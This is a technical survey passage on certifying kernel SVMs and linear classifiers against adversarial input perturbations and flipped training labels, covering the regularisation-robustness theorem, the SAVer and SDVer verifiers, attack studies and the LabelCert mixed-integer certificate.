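The theorem equating regularisation with robustness does not give a guarantee for each test point, so it does not imply that a smaller C gives larger certified radii. Summaries of the theorem can give the impression that it does. Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, states the shared budget correctly in the main text, but the abstract describes an adversary who can move training and testing points "within a ball of pre-determined radius", which sounds like a guarantee for each test point.

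The inference fails because the radius does not depend on the length of w. Halving w and b halves both the score and the norm of w, so their ratio, which is the radius, stays the same. C can affect the radius only by changing the direction of w, or the position of the boundary if there is a bias term.

The four-point example has no bias term, so only the direction of the weight vector matters. The table uses the weights found earlier and gives the radii for two test inputs, (1,2) and (2,0). Every classifier in the table assigns both inputs to the positive class.

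| C | Weights w | Length of w | Shared budget c = ‖w‖/C | ℓ2 radius at (1,2) | ℓ2 radius at (2,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 0.75 | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.58 | 0.79 | 2.21 | 0.63 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.36 | 3.61 | 1.94 | 1.66 |
| 0.01 | (0.03, 0.02) | 0.036 | 3.61 | 1.94 | 1.66 |

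Lowering C from 3 to 1 halves the length of the weight vector but doesn't change its direction, so every radius stays the same. Lowering C from 3 to 2 also strengthens regularisation, but it reduces the radius at (2,0) from 0.89 to 0.63. Over the whole range, the radius at (2,0) nearly doubles while the radius at (1,2) falls by 13%.

The two inputs behave differently because w changes direction as C decreases. Without a bias term, the ℓ2 radius is the length of the input times the cosine of its angle to w. At large C, w points exactly at (1,2), so that input has its largest possible radius. At small C, w has turned towards the horizontal axis, where (2,0) lies, so the radius at (1,2) is smaller and the one at (2,0) is larger. The ℓ∞ radii change in the same directions, falling from 1.67 to 1.4 at (1,2) and rising from 0.67 to 1.2 at (2,0).

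The budget column shows that the theorem's budget and the radii measure different things. The four points are separable, but each classifier in the table leaves at least one of them on or inside its margin, which is enough for the worst-case loss to equal the penalised loss at that classifier. As C falls from 3 to 0.1, the shared budget rises from 0.75 to 3.61, yet the radius at (1,2) shrinks. For C below 1/6, w is proportional to C, so ‖w‖/C is constant and every such C corresponds to the same budget, √13 or about 3.61. Any larger budget gives w = 0, so the prediction no longer depends on the input.

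### What the theorem does guarantee

The theorem limits the damage that shifts can do to the training set as a whole. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so after any shifts within the shared budget, the number of misclassified training points is at most

c‖w‖* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ)).

This bound also holds for separable data. In the four-point example with a shared budget of 0.4, the hinge loss at C = 3 is zero and the bound is 0.89, so no shift within the budget can cause an error. At C = 0.1 the penalty term falls to 0.14, but the hinge loss is 2.7, so the bound allows two errors. The classifier actually misclassifies only (1,−1), because the other three points are too far from the boundary for a shift within the budget to push them across it.

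The bound becomes looser at small C because correctly classified points with small scores still have a hinge loss close to 1. A small penalty term is therefore evidence of robustness only if the hinge loss is also small.

Xu and colleagues also use the theorem to explain why regularised classifiers do well on new data. They treat each test point as a shifted copy of a training point with the same label. As both sets grow, the share of test points that can be paired with a training point within any fixed distance approaches 100%. The average hinge loss plus a multiple of ‖w‖ then bounds the expected error, up to a term that vanishes as the training set grows. This result applies to ordinary test data, where test points differ from training points because of sampling. It doesn't cover an attacker who moves each test point towards the boundary.

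### Average distance and smallest distance

Tanay and Griffin (2018) show in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* that when strong regularisation keeps all scores small, minimising the hinge loss maximises the average distance from the training points to the boundary, counting distances for misclassified points as negative. If the classes are of equal size, the resulting classifier has the same direction as the kernel-mean classifier.

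In the four-point example, this average rises from 0.78 at C = 3 to 0.90 at C = 0.1. But the smallest distance falls from 0.45 to −0.28, because (1,−1) ends up on the wrong side. Which classifier is more robust depends on the budget:

| ℓ2 budget | Training points correct and certified, C = 3 | Training points correct and certified, C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
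| 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 1 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Tanay and Griffin found a similar conflict in real data. For every pair of digits in MNIST, they trained SVMs at 81 regularisation strengths, using 3,000 images of each digit. Weak regularisation gave the lowest training error, an intermediate strength gave the lowest test error, and strong regularisation gave the highest average distance. With the strongest regularisation, some classifiers had very high training and test errors. The average distance does not depend on the bias when the classes are balanced, so maximising it leaves the boundary poorly positioned.

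Regularisation should be weak if the goal is to maximise the minimum radius over the training set. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) showed that on separable data, the direction of the regularised classifier converges to one that maximises this radius as the penalty weight goes to zero. An SVM reaches such a direction at a finite C, which is 3 in the four-point example. In their experiments on synthetic separable data with more features than training points, a small enough penalty weight was sufficient.

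### Robustness on new inputs

A large minimum radius on the training set does not guarantee good certified accuracy on new inputs. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied linear models with many more features than training points. They trained logistic regression on perturbed inputs and compared the classifier that had the widest robust margin with versions that had a positive ridge penalty. The penalised classifiers had lower error under attack on new data, even though every training label was correct.

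For linear regression, Donhauser and colleagues could explain why a penalty helps. They split the error in the learned weights into a part along the true weight vector and a part at right angles to it. Their attacker can only perturb inputs at right angles to the true weights, so that the correct answer stays the same. These perturbations affect the prediction only through the second part of the error, and a moderate penalty shrinks that part faster than it increases the first. Regularisation here helps by changing the direction of the weights. In classification, they state that the length of the weight vector has no effect on robust accuracy.

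Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, note that Xu and colleagues gave no empirical evidence of robustness. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* reports some for linear SVMs. The researchers trained SVMs with C = 100 and C = 0.01 on 5,900 images of the digits 8 and 9, then attacked 1,000 test images with ℓ2 budgets of up to 5. They chose the two values of C to give similar clean accuracy and averaged the results over ten repetitions. The more strongly regularised SVM (C = 0.01) was less vulnerable.

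This is good evidence that a smaller C can help at test time. For a linear classifier, the best ℓ2 attack is known exactly, so the error under attack should be close to one minus the certified accuracy, apart from the limits on pixel values. The paper attributes the result to smaller input gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as the input moves. This explanation is less convincing for linear classifiers, because halving w halves the gradient wherever the hinge loss is active but leaves every radius unchanged. The SVM with C = 0.01 must have had a better-placed boundary, which can't be inferred from the size of its gradients. Two values of C on one pair of digits are also too few to establish whether robustness improves steadily between them or would keep improving below 0.01.

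### Matching the penalty to the attack

The theorem is more useful for choosing which norm to penalise than for choosing how small C should be. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) uses it to match the penalty to the attack. The Euclidean penalty in a standard SVM suits shifts measured by Euclidean distance, while the sum of the absolute weights is the matching penalty for an attacker who can change every pixel a little.

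On 784-pixel images, two classifiers can have weight vectors of the same Euclidean length while the sums of their absolute weights differ by a factor of up to 28. The standard SVM penalty is the same for both, but an image with the same score under each can have ℓ∞ radii that differ by up to that factor.

Faghri and colleagues' results on synthetic data matched this prediction. Penalising the sum of absolute weights gave the largest minimum radius against ℓ∞ attacks, and the Euclidean penalty gave the largest against ℓ2 attacks. The advantage of the matching penalty grew with the ratio of features to training points.

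Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, combined a separate perturbation budget for each training point with a norm penalty. They analysed Gaussian data in the limit of many features and many training points. Penalising the dual of the norm used to measure the attack could significantly improve both robustness and clean accuracy. When data were scarce, the choice of norm mattered more as the perturbations grew.

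*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) reports that, on MNIST, a larger penalty on the weights' absolute values narrowed the gap between training and test error under ℓ∞ attacks. A strong enough penalty can also close this gap by raising the training error, so a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean a lower test error.

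## How are kernel classifiers certified against perturbed inputs, and does regularisation help?

The certified radius of a linear classifier can be computed with one division. Most kernel classifiers have no such formula, so their certificates are lower bounds on the true radius, and some are much looser than others. Changing the regularisation parameter C can alter both the classifier's real robustness and how much of that robustness a given method can certify. The main verifiers for kernel SVMs have been tested only at fixed C, so most of the experimental evidence on regularisation comes from attacks.

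### Why there is no formula

With a Gaussian kernel, the score is a sum of bumps, one centred on each support vector. Positive training points raise the score nearby and negative ones lower it. The decision boundary, where the bumps cancel, is curved and can have several separate pieces.

An exact certificate still requires the lowest signed score in the allowed region, but finding it is no longer a convex problem. The score can have several local minima, so a search that always moves downhill may stop at one that isn't the lowest. A search that finds a negative score has found an attack, but finding only positive scores doesn't prove that no attack exists. Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, note that with a sigmoid kernel the problem belongs to a class that is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial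 time.

### The function-norm certificate

The simplest certificate applies the linear argument in the kernel's feature space. There the classifier is a vector f, an input x becomes a vector φ(x), and the score is their inner product. If an attacker replaces x with x′, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖.

The first factor is the function norm. The second is the kernel distance between the two inputs, and its square is k(x,x) + k(x′,x′) − 2k(x,x′), where k is the kernel similarity. For a Gaussian kernel and two inputs a Euclidean distance d apart, the kernel distance is

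√(2 − 2·exp(−d²/(2σ²))).

Wu, Hu and Gu credit Xu and colleagues with the general form of this bound, which covers any kernel that decreases with distance (*Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, 2021).

The prediction is safe while the largest possible change is smaller than |f(x)|. Writing m for the ratio |f(x)|/‖f‖ and solving for d gives the certified radius

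σ·√(−2·ln(1 − m²/2)).

With σ = 1, ratios m of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 give radii of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.52, so the radius is roughly σm when m is small. The ratio cannot exceed 1, which caps the radius at 1.18σ. Bounding the angle between φ(x) and φ(x′) instead of the distance removes the cap and gives a radius of σ·√(−ln(1 − m²)), but this is less than 4% larger for ratios up to 0.5.

As with a linear classifier, C affects this radius only by changing the ratio of the score to the norm. For example, suppose three training points lie on a line, with positive points at 0 and 1 and a negative point at 2, and that σ = 1 and there is no bias term. In one dimension, it is easy to find the exact radii by solving for the boundary directly.

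| C | Function norm | Ratio at 0 | Certified radius at 0 | Exact radius at 0 | Ratio at 2 | Certified radius at 2 | Exact radius at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.50 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.65 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 1.75 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

As C falls from 3 to 0.4, the function norm drops by 71%. The input at 0 becomes more robust, but the exact radius of the input at 2 halves. At C = 3 the boundary is halfway between the points at 1 and 2. At C = 0.4 all three dual variables are equal, so the two positive points outweigh the negative one and move the boundary towards it.

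An incomplete certificate can also exaggerate the effect of regularisation. In the table, the certified radius at 0 rises by 82% while the exact radius rises by only 17%, so most of the apparent improvement comes from a tighter bound.

On images, the certificate is often too weak to be useful. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.1 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 2.8. With a ratio of 0.3, proving robustness to that change would require σ above 9. The bound is loose because it allows φ(x) to move in any direction in feature space, most of which do not correspond to any real change in the input.

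### Using the slope near the input

The function norm ‖f‖ also limits the slope of the score, which with a Gaussian kernel is at most ‖f‖/σ everywhere. In the three-point example at C = 3, this limit is 2.25. The score reaches a slope of 2.24 at the boundary but is much flatter near the input at 0.

A local bound uses the classifier's slope near the input. If the slope never exceeds L within distance R of the input x, the prediction cannot change within a distance of R or |f(x)|/L, whichever is smaller. At the input 0, the score is 1.20, and the slope stays below 1.31 within a distance of 0.91. The certified radius is therefore 0.91, compared with 0.55 from the function norm. In high dimensions, it is difficult to find a reliable value for L.

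In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived input-specific lower bounds on the size of the perturbation needed to change the decision of a kernel method or neural network. They also used the analysis to design Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, a training penalty that improved robustness with little or no loss of predictive performance.

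*Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020) takes a related approach, training kernel machines with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the score. Computing this constant exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, which is one reason to use kernel machines. The paper reports higher robustness than the best earlier methods. C penalises the slope only indirectly, through the function norm, and two classifiers with the same norm can have very different slopes.

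### SAVer: following the whole region through the classifier

*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) presents SAVer, a verifier that computes with the whole set of allowed inputs at once. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) identified no other verification method for SVMs.

SAVer first replaces each pixel value with an interval. With a perturbation budget of 0.02, a pixel of value 0.5 becomes [0.48, 0.52]. SAVer then computes the classifier's score from these intervals. If the resulting interval lies entirely above or entirely below zero, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

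Interval arithmetic is fast, but it treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. If x lies in [−1, 1], then x − x evaluates to [−2, 2] instead of zero. The same problem arises in a kernel SVM, where every pixel appears once for each support vector, so the calculation in effect allows an attacker to give the same pixel a different value in each term.

To reduce this error, SAVer also uses reduced affine forms, which represent each quantity as a constant, plus a multiple of a variable εᵢ for each pixel i, plus one error term. All the variables range over [−1, 1]. With this form, x − x becomes ε − ε, which is zero.

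Ranzato and Zanella illustrate this with a degree-2 polynomial kernel, four support vectors and the input (5, 1), where each coordinate can change by up to 1. The coordinates become 5 + ε₁ and 1 + ε₂. For the support vector (8, 7), the kernel value is

(47 + 8ε₁ + 7ε₂)² = 2209 + 752ε₁ + 658ε₂ + (8ε₁ + 7ε₂)².

The last term is not linear, but it must lie between 0 and 225. SAVer replaces it with 112.5 plus or minus an error of at most 112.5, then weights and adds the expressions for all four support vectors. The linear parts largely cancel, leaving a coefficient of only 0.001 on ε₂. The errors cannot cancel, so they add up to 0.753. The final score lies between 0.20 and 3.07, so it is always positive and the prediction is certified as robust. Intervals alone give a range of −9.23 to 12.74, which includes zero, so they cannot certify the prediction.

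For a Gaussian kernel, SAVer similarly replaces the exponential with a linear approximation plus an error term that covers the difference. Neither method is always better, so SAVer runs both and keeps the overlap of the two final ranges. If one gives [−4, 16] and the other [−6, 14], the true score must lie in [−4, 14].

For ten classes, the SVMs use 45 two-class classifiers, one for each pair of classes, and predict the class with the most votes. SAVer calculates the minimum and maximum number of votes each class can receive, and proves robustness if the predicted class's minimum exceeds every other class's maximum. Because this step treats each class's votes separately, it can lose information even when all 45 classifiers are linear and the result for each pair is exact. For example, two rival classes may each be able to gain votes, but never on the same altered image.

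### What SAVer proves on images

Ranzato and Zanella mainly tested SVMs with linear, Gaussian and polynomial kernels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same 28 × 28 format. They limited how much the attacker could change each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They left out the test images that each SVM misclassified, between 3% and 7% on these two datasets.

Zanella's short summary, also titled *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, gives exact figures for the Gaussian kernel on MNIST. The other columns come from a comparison with DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks, on the first 100 test images. One network had standard training and the other had adversarial training, which uses attacked inputs.

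| Budget per pixel | Gaussian SVM, main MNIST test | Gaussian SVM, first 100 images | Degree-9 polynomial SVM, first 100 images | Adversarially trained network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.83% | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 99.57% | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 99.19% | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 93.58% | | | | |
| 0.07 | 67.76% | | | | |
| 0.10 | 16.38% | | | | |

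These figures are impressive for an SVM without special training, but the gap between the SVMs and the networks is hard to interpret. Both verifiers are incomplete, so the low percentages, including the 16.38% at a budget of 0.10, may partly reflect loose bounds. Ranzato and Zanella also had to estimate the DeepPoly percentages from published charts.

The Gaussian SVM had the highest proved robustness of the kernels tested on MNIST. SAVer proved less robustness on Fashion-MNIST, where results are reported mainly as curves. The difference between the datasets was especially large for an attack that can change an image's border arbitrarily. MNIST borders are mostly blank, while the clothing in Fashion-MNIST often reaches the edge.

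SAVer also proved robustness less often as the training set grew from 1,000 images to 60,000. Ranzato and Zanella attribute this to overfitting. Looser bounds could be another cause, because a larger training set usually produces more support vectors and each one contributes to the error term.

Strong regularisation could have the same side effect, since at small C every training point is a support vector. It also slows verification, because running time grows in proportion to the number of support vectors. The Gaussian SVM in the table took about 0.42 seconds per image at every budget.

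### The dual verifier

Liu, Gu and Qin's verifier, SDVer, computes a tighter bound by optimisation. It first rewrites the SVM as a small neural network. For a Gaussian kernel, the first layer subtracts each support vector from the input and squares the differences. The second adds the squares for each support vector and applies the exponential. The output is the SVM's usual weighted sum of these kernel values.

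The verifier then treats the values in each layer as separate variables, each with an upper and lower limit, and links them with equations. Minimising the score subject to these equations is the original hard problem. SDVer instead drops the equations and adds a penalty to the score for violating them, with weights called Lagrange multipliers.

We can return to x − x, with x between −1 and 1, and write it as x − z, where z has the same range and must equal x. If we drop the constraint z = x, the minimum is −2. If we drop the constraint but add the term λ(z − x), the expression becomes (1 − λ)(x − z), and at λ = 1 its minimum is 0, the correct answer. Any other value of λ gives a lower minimum, which is still a valid lower bound. In general, the added term is zero whenever the constraints are satisfied, so the relaxed minimum can never exceed the true one.

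When the Lagrange multipliers are fixed, the relaxed problem splits into many single-variable problems. SDVer solves these, adjusts the multipliers to raise the bound and repeats. A positive bound proves robustness even if the multipliers are not yet optimal.

Liu and colleagues compared SDVer with SAVer on two-class SVMs that separate 0 from 1, 4 from 9, ankle boots from bags, and shirts from coats. They used the first 100 images of each test set. The SVMs classified all 100 images correctly in each task except shirts and coats, where accuracy was between 86% and 93%.

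| Kernel | Share proved robust by SDVer compared with SAVer |
|---|---|
| Linear | the same |
| Polynomial, degree 2 or 3 | the same or slightly higher |
| Gaussian | higher in all four tasks |

Both verifiers analysed SVMs with the same parameters, so the extra robustness proved for the Gaussian kernel comes from a tighter bound. SAVer therefore underestimates the robustness of Gaussian SVMs. This makes its finding that the Gaussian kernel is the most robust on MNIST more credible, but it is also a reason not to use SAVer alone to compare values of C.

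SDVer has no speed advantage, with a limit of up to 10.35 million optimisation steps, and it handles only two classes. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes a newer option, which translates SVMs into a format that the general-purpose verifier PyRAT can check. On a linear MNIST model, PyRAT's answers agreed with SAVer's. It took about a hundred times as long, but it can also check properties other than robustness.

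None of these verifier studies reports the effect of changing C or the kernel width, but the effect of C can be derived in the small-C regime without a bias term. There, C only rescales the score, so an exact verifier must return the same result at every C below the threshold. Finding the effect above the threshold would require training SVMs at several values of C and verifying each one, preferably with more than one verifier.

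### What attacks show about regularisation

Yadav and colleagues ran the broadest test of regularisation in kernel machines, but they used attacks and did not compute certificates. They report robust accuracy, the share of test points still classified correctly after an attack, which is only an upper limit on the accuracy that any certificate could prove.

The study compared kernel ridge regression, kernel SVMs and kernel logistic regression with neural networks on five image datasets, and tested a smaller set of models on three tabular datasets. For the main comparison, it selected the settings with the best clean accuracy on validation data and then attacked the resulting models. Most attacks used the gradient of the loss to search for a damaging change to the input within the allowed perturbation size.

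SVM results differ greatly between kernels. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), uses distance where the Gaussian uses squared distance. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters. A budget of 8/255 is about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1, and 20/255 is about 0.08.

| Dataset | Kernel | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Laplacian | 90.0% | 69.1% | 34.8% |
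| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | 89.6% | 50.7% | 8.3% |
| KMNIST | Laplacian | 90.5% | 82.9% | 60.4% |
| KMNIST | Gaussian | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% |

These figures depend heavily on the attack. The Gaussian SVM on Fashion-MNIST kept 8.3% accuracy at 20/255 against the gradient attack, but 50.2% against an attack that could only query the model's outputs. Testing with only the second attack would have greatly overstated the classifier's robustness.

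Yadav and colleagues tested regularisation by varying the ridge parameter λ in kernel ridge regression with a Laplacian kernel, keeping the length scale σ fixed. Small and moderate values made little difference. Much larger values improved robust accuracy against large perturbations on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST (an extended version of MNIST), but reduced clean accuracy. Regularisation had no consistent benefit on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. No single λ was best across datasets and attack strengths.

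The formula for ridge regression suggests why λ has to be large. Ridge regression multiplies the part of the labels along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix by 1/(μ + λ), where μ is the eigenvalue. If μ = 1, the multiplier is 0.9999 at λ = 0.0001 and 0.91 at λ = 0.1, so changing λ over most of this range barely changes the classifier. At λ = 1 the multiplier is 0.5. The useful range of λ therefore depends on the eigenvalues, which differ between datasets. It also has an upper limit, because at very large λ the predictions converge to those of the kernel-mean classifier.

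### Length scale and smoothness

The length scale had a clearer effect with the Laplacian kernel. Smaller length scales generally gave higher robust accuracy as attacks grew stronger, but often lower clean accuracy. With the Gaussian kernel, the pattern was less regular and varied between datasets.

Yadav and colleagues also varied the smoothness of the kernel using the Matérn family, whose parameter ν gives the Laplacian kernel at ν = 1/2 and approaches the Gaussian as ν goes to infinity. With λ and σ fixed, robust accuracy fell as ν rose on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, but showed no clear pattern on Fashion-MNIST.

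These results conflict with what the function-norm certificate would suggest. For the Laplacian kernel, the certified radius is −σ·ln(1 − m²/2), so a ratio of m = 0.3 gives a radius of only 0.046σ, compared with 0.30σ for the Gaussian kernel. The certificate is weaker for the Laplacian kernel because that kernel drops sharply as soon as two inputs differ. Yet the Laplacian SVM did better against strong attacks on both datasets in the table, so choosing a kernel by its function-norm radius could mean rejecting the more robust one. The attacks may also have been less effective against the Laplacian kernel, though Yadav and colleagues found no general sign of this in ordinary kernel machines.

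### Training against attacks

Instead of adjusting C or λ, training can include the attack. Wu and colleagues did this for kernel SVMs by allowing each training point to move a fixed distance in feature space. If ε′ is the kernel distance for an input change of length ε, the worst-case hinge loss has the same form as for a linear classifier. Without a bias term, it is

max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + ε′‖f‖).

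As in the linear case, a loss below 1 means the point is certified, so the method trains directly for the function-norm certificate. To make training practical on large datasets, each step uses one randomly chosen training point and a random approximation of the kernel.

This training changes little when regularisation is already strong. If C is so small that every training point still has a positive loss, the extra term reduces the norm of f without changing its direction. f then makes the same predictions as the kernel-mean classifier, unless ε′ is large enough to shrink f to zero.

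Yadav and colleagues consider the allowed region in feature space too conservative, for the same reason that the function-norm certificate is loose. They instead penalise the slope of the score at each training point. On KMNIST, a Gaussian logistic classifier trained this way had 88.4% clean accuracy and kept 82.4% at a budget of 20/255, compared with 93.1% and 49.5% for the Gaussian SVM. The penalty explains only part of the difference, because kernel logistic regression without it was already much more robust than the SVM at large budgets. The method is also slow to train, taking about 86,000 seconds on all ten classes of Fashion-MNIST, compared with 30 for ordinary kernel logistic regression.

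A low slope at the training points does not guarantee a low slope at a new input, so this method does not provide a certificate by itself. The trained classifier also contains derivatives of the kernel, which SAVer and SDVer were not designed to handle. Its function norm can still be computed, so the function-norm certificate applies.

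## Why is it hard to certify an SVM against flipped training labels at an arbitrary C?

After a label flip, retraining can change every dual variable, so at an arbitrary C the combined effect of several flips is not the sum of their separate effects. An exact proof requires searching over combinations of flips, and published experiments have done this for training sets of up to 120 labels. A simple formula gives a safe bound at any C, but the bound weakens as C grows.

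### Why flips cannot be judged one at a time

Suppose three training points are all at x = 1 and have positive labels. The kernel is linear, there is no bias term, and the test point is also at x = 1, so its score is the weight w.

| Labels flipped | Score at C = 10 | Score at C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.3 |

At C = 10, training still gives w = 1 after the first flip, because two positive copies outweigh one negative copy. The second flip reverses the majority and moves the score by 2. Testing each label separately would therefore suggest that none of them matters, although flipping any two changes the prediction. At C = 0.1, every dual variable equals C and each flip lowers the score by 0.2, so adding up the separate effects gives the correct combined effect.

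The attacker's task is a two-level problem. At the upper level, the attacker picks labels ỹ that differ from the true ones in at most r places. At the lower level, training picks the dual variables α that are optimal for ỹ. The attacker wants the lowest value of

sign(f(t)) · Σᵢ ỹᵢ αᵢ Qₜᵢ,

where f(t) is the score before the attack. The attacker controls α only indirectly, through the labels.

One way to find this lowest value is to retrain on every allowed set of labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues call this infeasible beyond one or two flips, which seems too pessimistic for their smallest training sets. Twenty labels can be set in about a million ways. At a millisecond per training run, trying them all would take under 20 minutes, and the same runs would cover every test point. With 100 labels, though, up to five flips give 79 million labellings, which would take 22 hours at the same speed,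 and up to ten flips would take more than 500 years.

### LabelCert: writing training as constraints

LabelCert, the method of Sabanayagam and colleagues, turns the two levels into one by replacing training with its optimality conditions. The dual problem is convex, and for any labels the choice αᵢ = C/2 lies strictly inside the allowed range. Together these facts guarantee that α is optimal exactly when the conditions hold. They require two non-negative numbers uᵢ and vᵢ for each training point, with

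ỹᵢ·f(xᵢ) − 1 = uᵢ − vᵢ, uᵢαᵢ = 0 and vᵢ(C − αᵢ) = 0.

Here f is the retrained classifier, uᵢ is the amount by which point i clears its margin, and vᵢ is its hinge loss. The two products express the rules that a point beyond its margin has α = 0 and a point with positive hinge loss has α = C.

The attack and the training now form a single problem, but it multiplies unknowns together. The score contains ỹᵢαᵢ, and the margins contain ỹᵢỹⱼαⱼ. LabelCert removes these products without approximation, using the fact that a label can only be +1 or −1. It introduces a new variable zᵢ for ỹᵢαᵢ and requires

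−αᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ αᵢ and αᵢ − C(1 − ỹᵢ) ≤ zᵢ ≤ C(1 + ỹᵢ) − αᵢ.

If ỹᵢ = +1, the first condition requires zᵢ to be at most αᵢ and the second requires it to be at least αᵢ, so zᵢ = αᵢ. If ỹᵢ = −1, the same reasoning gives zᵢ = −αᵢ. The margins now contain products ỹᵢzⱼ, and LabelCert replaces each product with its own variable Rᵢⱼ in the same way.

That leaves the products that must equal zero. Each is an either-or condition, so LabelCert adds two switches per training point, sᵢ and hᵢ, which can only be 0 or 1:

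uᵢ ≤ Mᵢsᵢ and αᵢ ≤ C(1 − sᵢ),

vᵢ ≤ Nᵢhᵢ and αᵢ ≥ C·hᵢ.

If sᵢ = 1, the point can lie beyond its margin, but its dual variable must be zero. If hᵢ = 1, the point can have a positive hinge loss, but its dual variable must equal C. If both are 0, the point lies exactly on its margin.

The constants Mᵢ and Nᵢ must be large enough never to exclude a genuine solution. In two-level problems it is usually very difficult to find constants that are certain to be valid. Here the cap on the dual variables provides them, because no training point can score more than C times its row sum in the kernel matrix:

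Mᵢ = C · Σⱼ |Qᵢⱼ| − 1 and Nᵢ = C · Σⱼ |Qᵢⱼ| + 1.

Sabanayagam and colleagues describe these as the tightest possible values. That is true if we know only that each dual variable lies between 0 and C.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. No step is an approximation, so the program's minimum is the attacker's true minimum and the certificate is exact. The certificate works for an SVM with any kernel and, through the neural tangent kernel, for infinitely wide neural networks.

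### What a larger C does to the search

C appears in almost every part of this program. It caps the dual variables, sets the constants that define zᵢ and Rᵢⱼ, and multiplies the row sums in Mᵢ and Nᵢ. The answer is correct whatever the value of C, but C affects how much computation the solver needs.

A MILP solver begins by letting the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its minimum cannot exceed the true one. If the relaxed minimum is positive, the prediction is robust and the search can stop. Otherwise the solver picks one of the 0-or-1 variables, fixes it at 0 and then at 1, and repeats these steps on each branch. The further the relaxed minimum is below the true one, the more branches the solver may need.

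In the three-point example with one flip allowed, the true minimum is 1 for any C of at least 1. The relaxation allows the flip to be spread over all three points, giving each a label of 1/3. Setting every αᵢ to C/3 and every zᵢ to −C/3 then satisfies every constraint and gives a score of −C. The solver therefore starts from a bound of −10 at C = 10 and −1,000 at C = 1,000. The switch constants Nᵢ also grow with C, from 31 at C = 10 to 3,001 at C = 1,000, although no labelling of these points gives a hinge loss above 2. Commercial solvers tighten such bounds before branching, so the effect in practice may be smaller.

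This can happen on real data too. If the kernel matrix is invertible, then for every possible labelling there is a classifier that fits it with zero hinge loss. Above a certain C, the cap on the dual variables therefore doesn't affect the solution for any labelling, so the correct certificate stops changing while the constants in the program keep growing with C.

At the other end of the range, where C is small, the program reduces to choosing the labels. Mᵢ reaches zero when C times the row sum equals 1, so at the small-C threshold no point can clear its margin under any labels. Below the threshold, every point has a positive hinge loss, which forces hᵢ = 1 and αᵢ = C. Mohgaonkar and colleagues then find the worst labels with a greedy method that needs no solver.

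### Problem sizes and running times

With n training labels, the program has n² + 5n continuous variables and 3n binary ones, which are a label and two switches for each point. For 20 labels, that is 500 continuous and 60 binary variables. For 1,000 labels, it is about a million continuous and 3,000 binary.

Sabanayagam and colleagues used graphs with up to 4,660 nodes, but only the labelled nodes count towards n. They labelled ten nodes per class on every dataset except the citation graph Citeseer, where they labelled 20. They report these solving times:

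| Problem | Labels | Certificate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class Cora-ML, one test node | 20 | exact | seconds to minutes |
| Two-class Cora-ML, 50 test nodes at once | 20 | exact, collective | 4.2 hours on average, up to 3 days |
| Six-class Citeseer, one test node | 120 | exact | 1 to 30 minutes |
| Seven-class Cora-ML, one test node | 70 | incomplete | about 20 minutes, occasionally up to 6 hours |

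The last row is the best available evidence that C affects the solver's running time. With several classes, the exact program needs a full set of binary variables for each class, which by the paper's formula is 2,165 for Citeseer and 1,476 for Cora-ML. Yet the solver finished only the larger problem, Citeseer, in a reasonable time. Sabanayagam and colleagues attribute this to the larger values of C on Cora-ML, which were 0.003 to 0.004, compared with 0.0001 on Citeseer.

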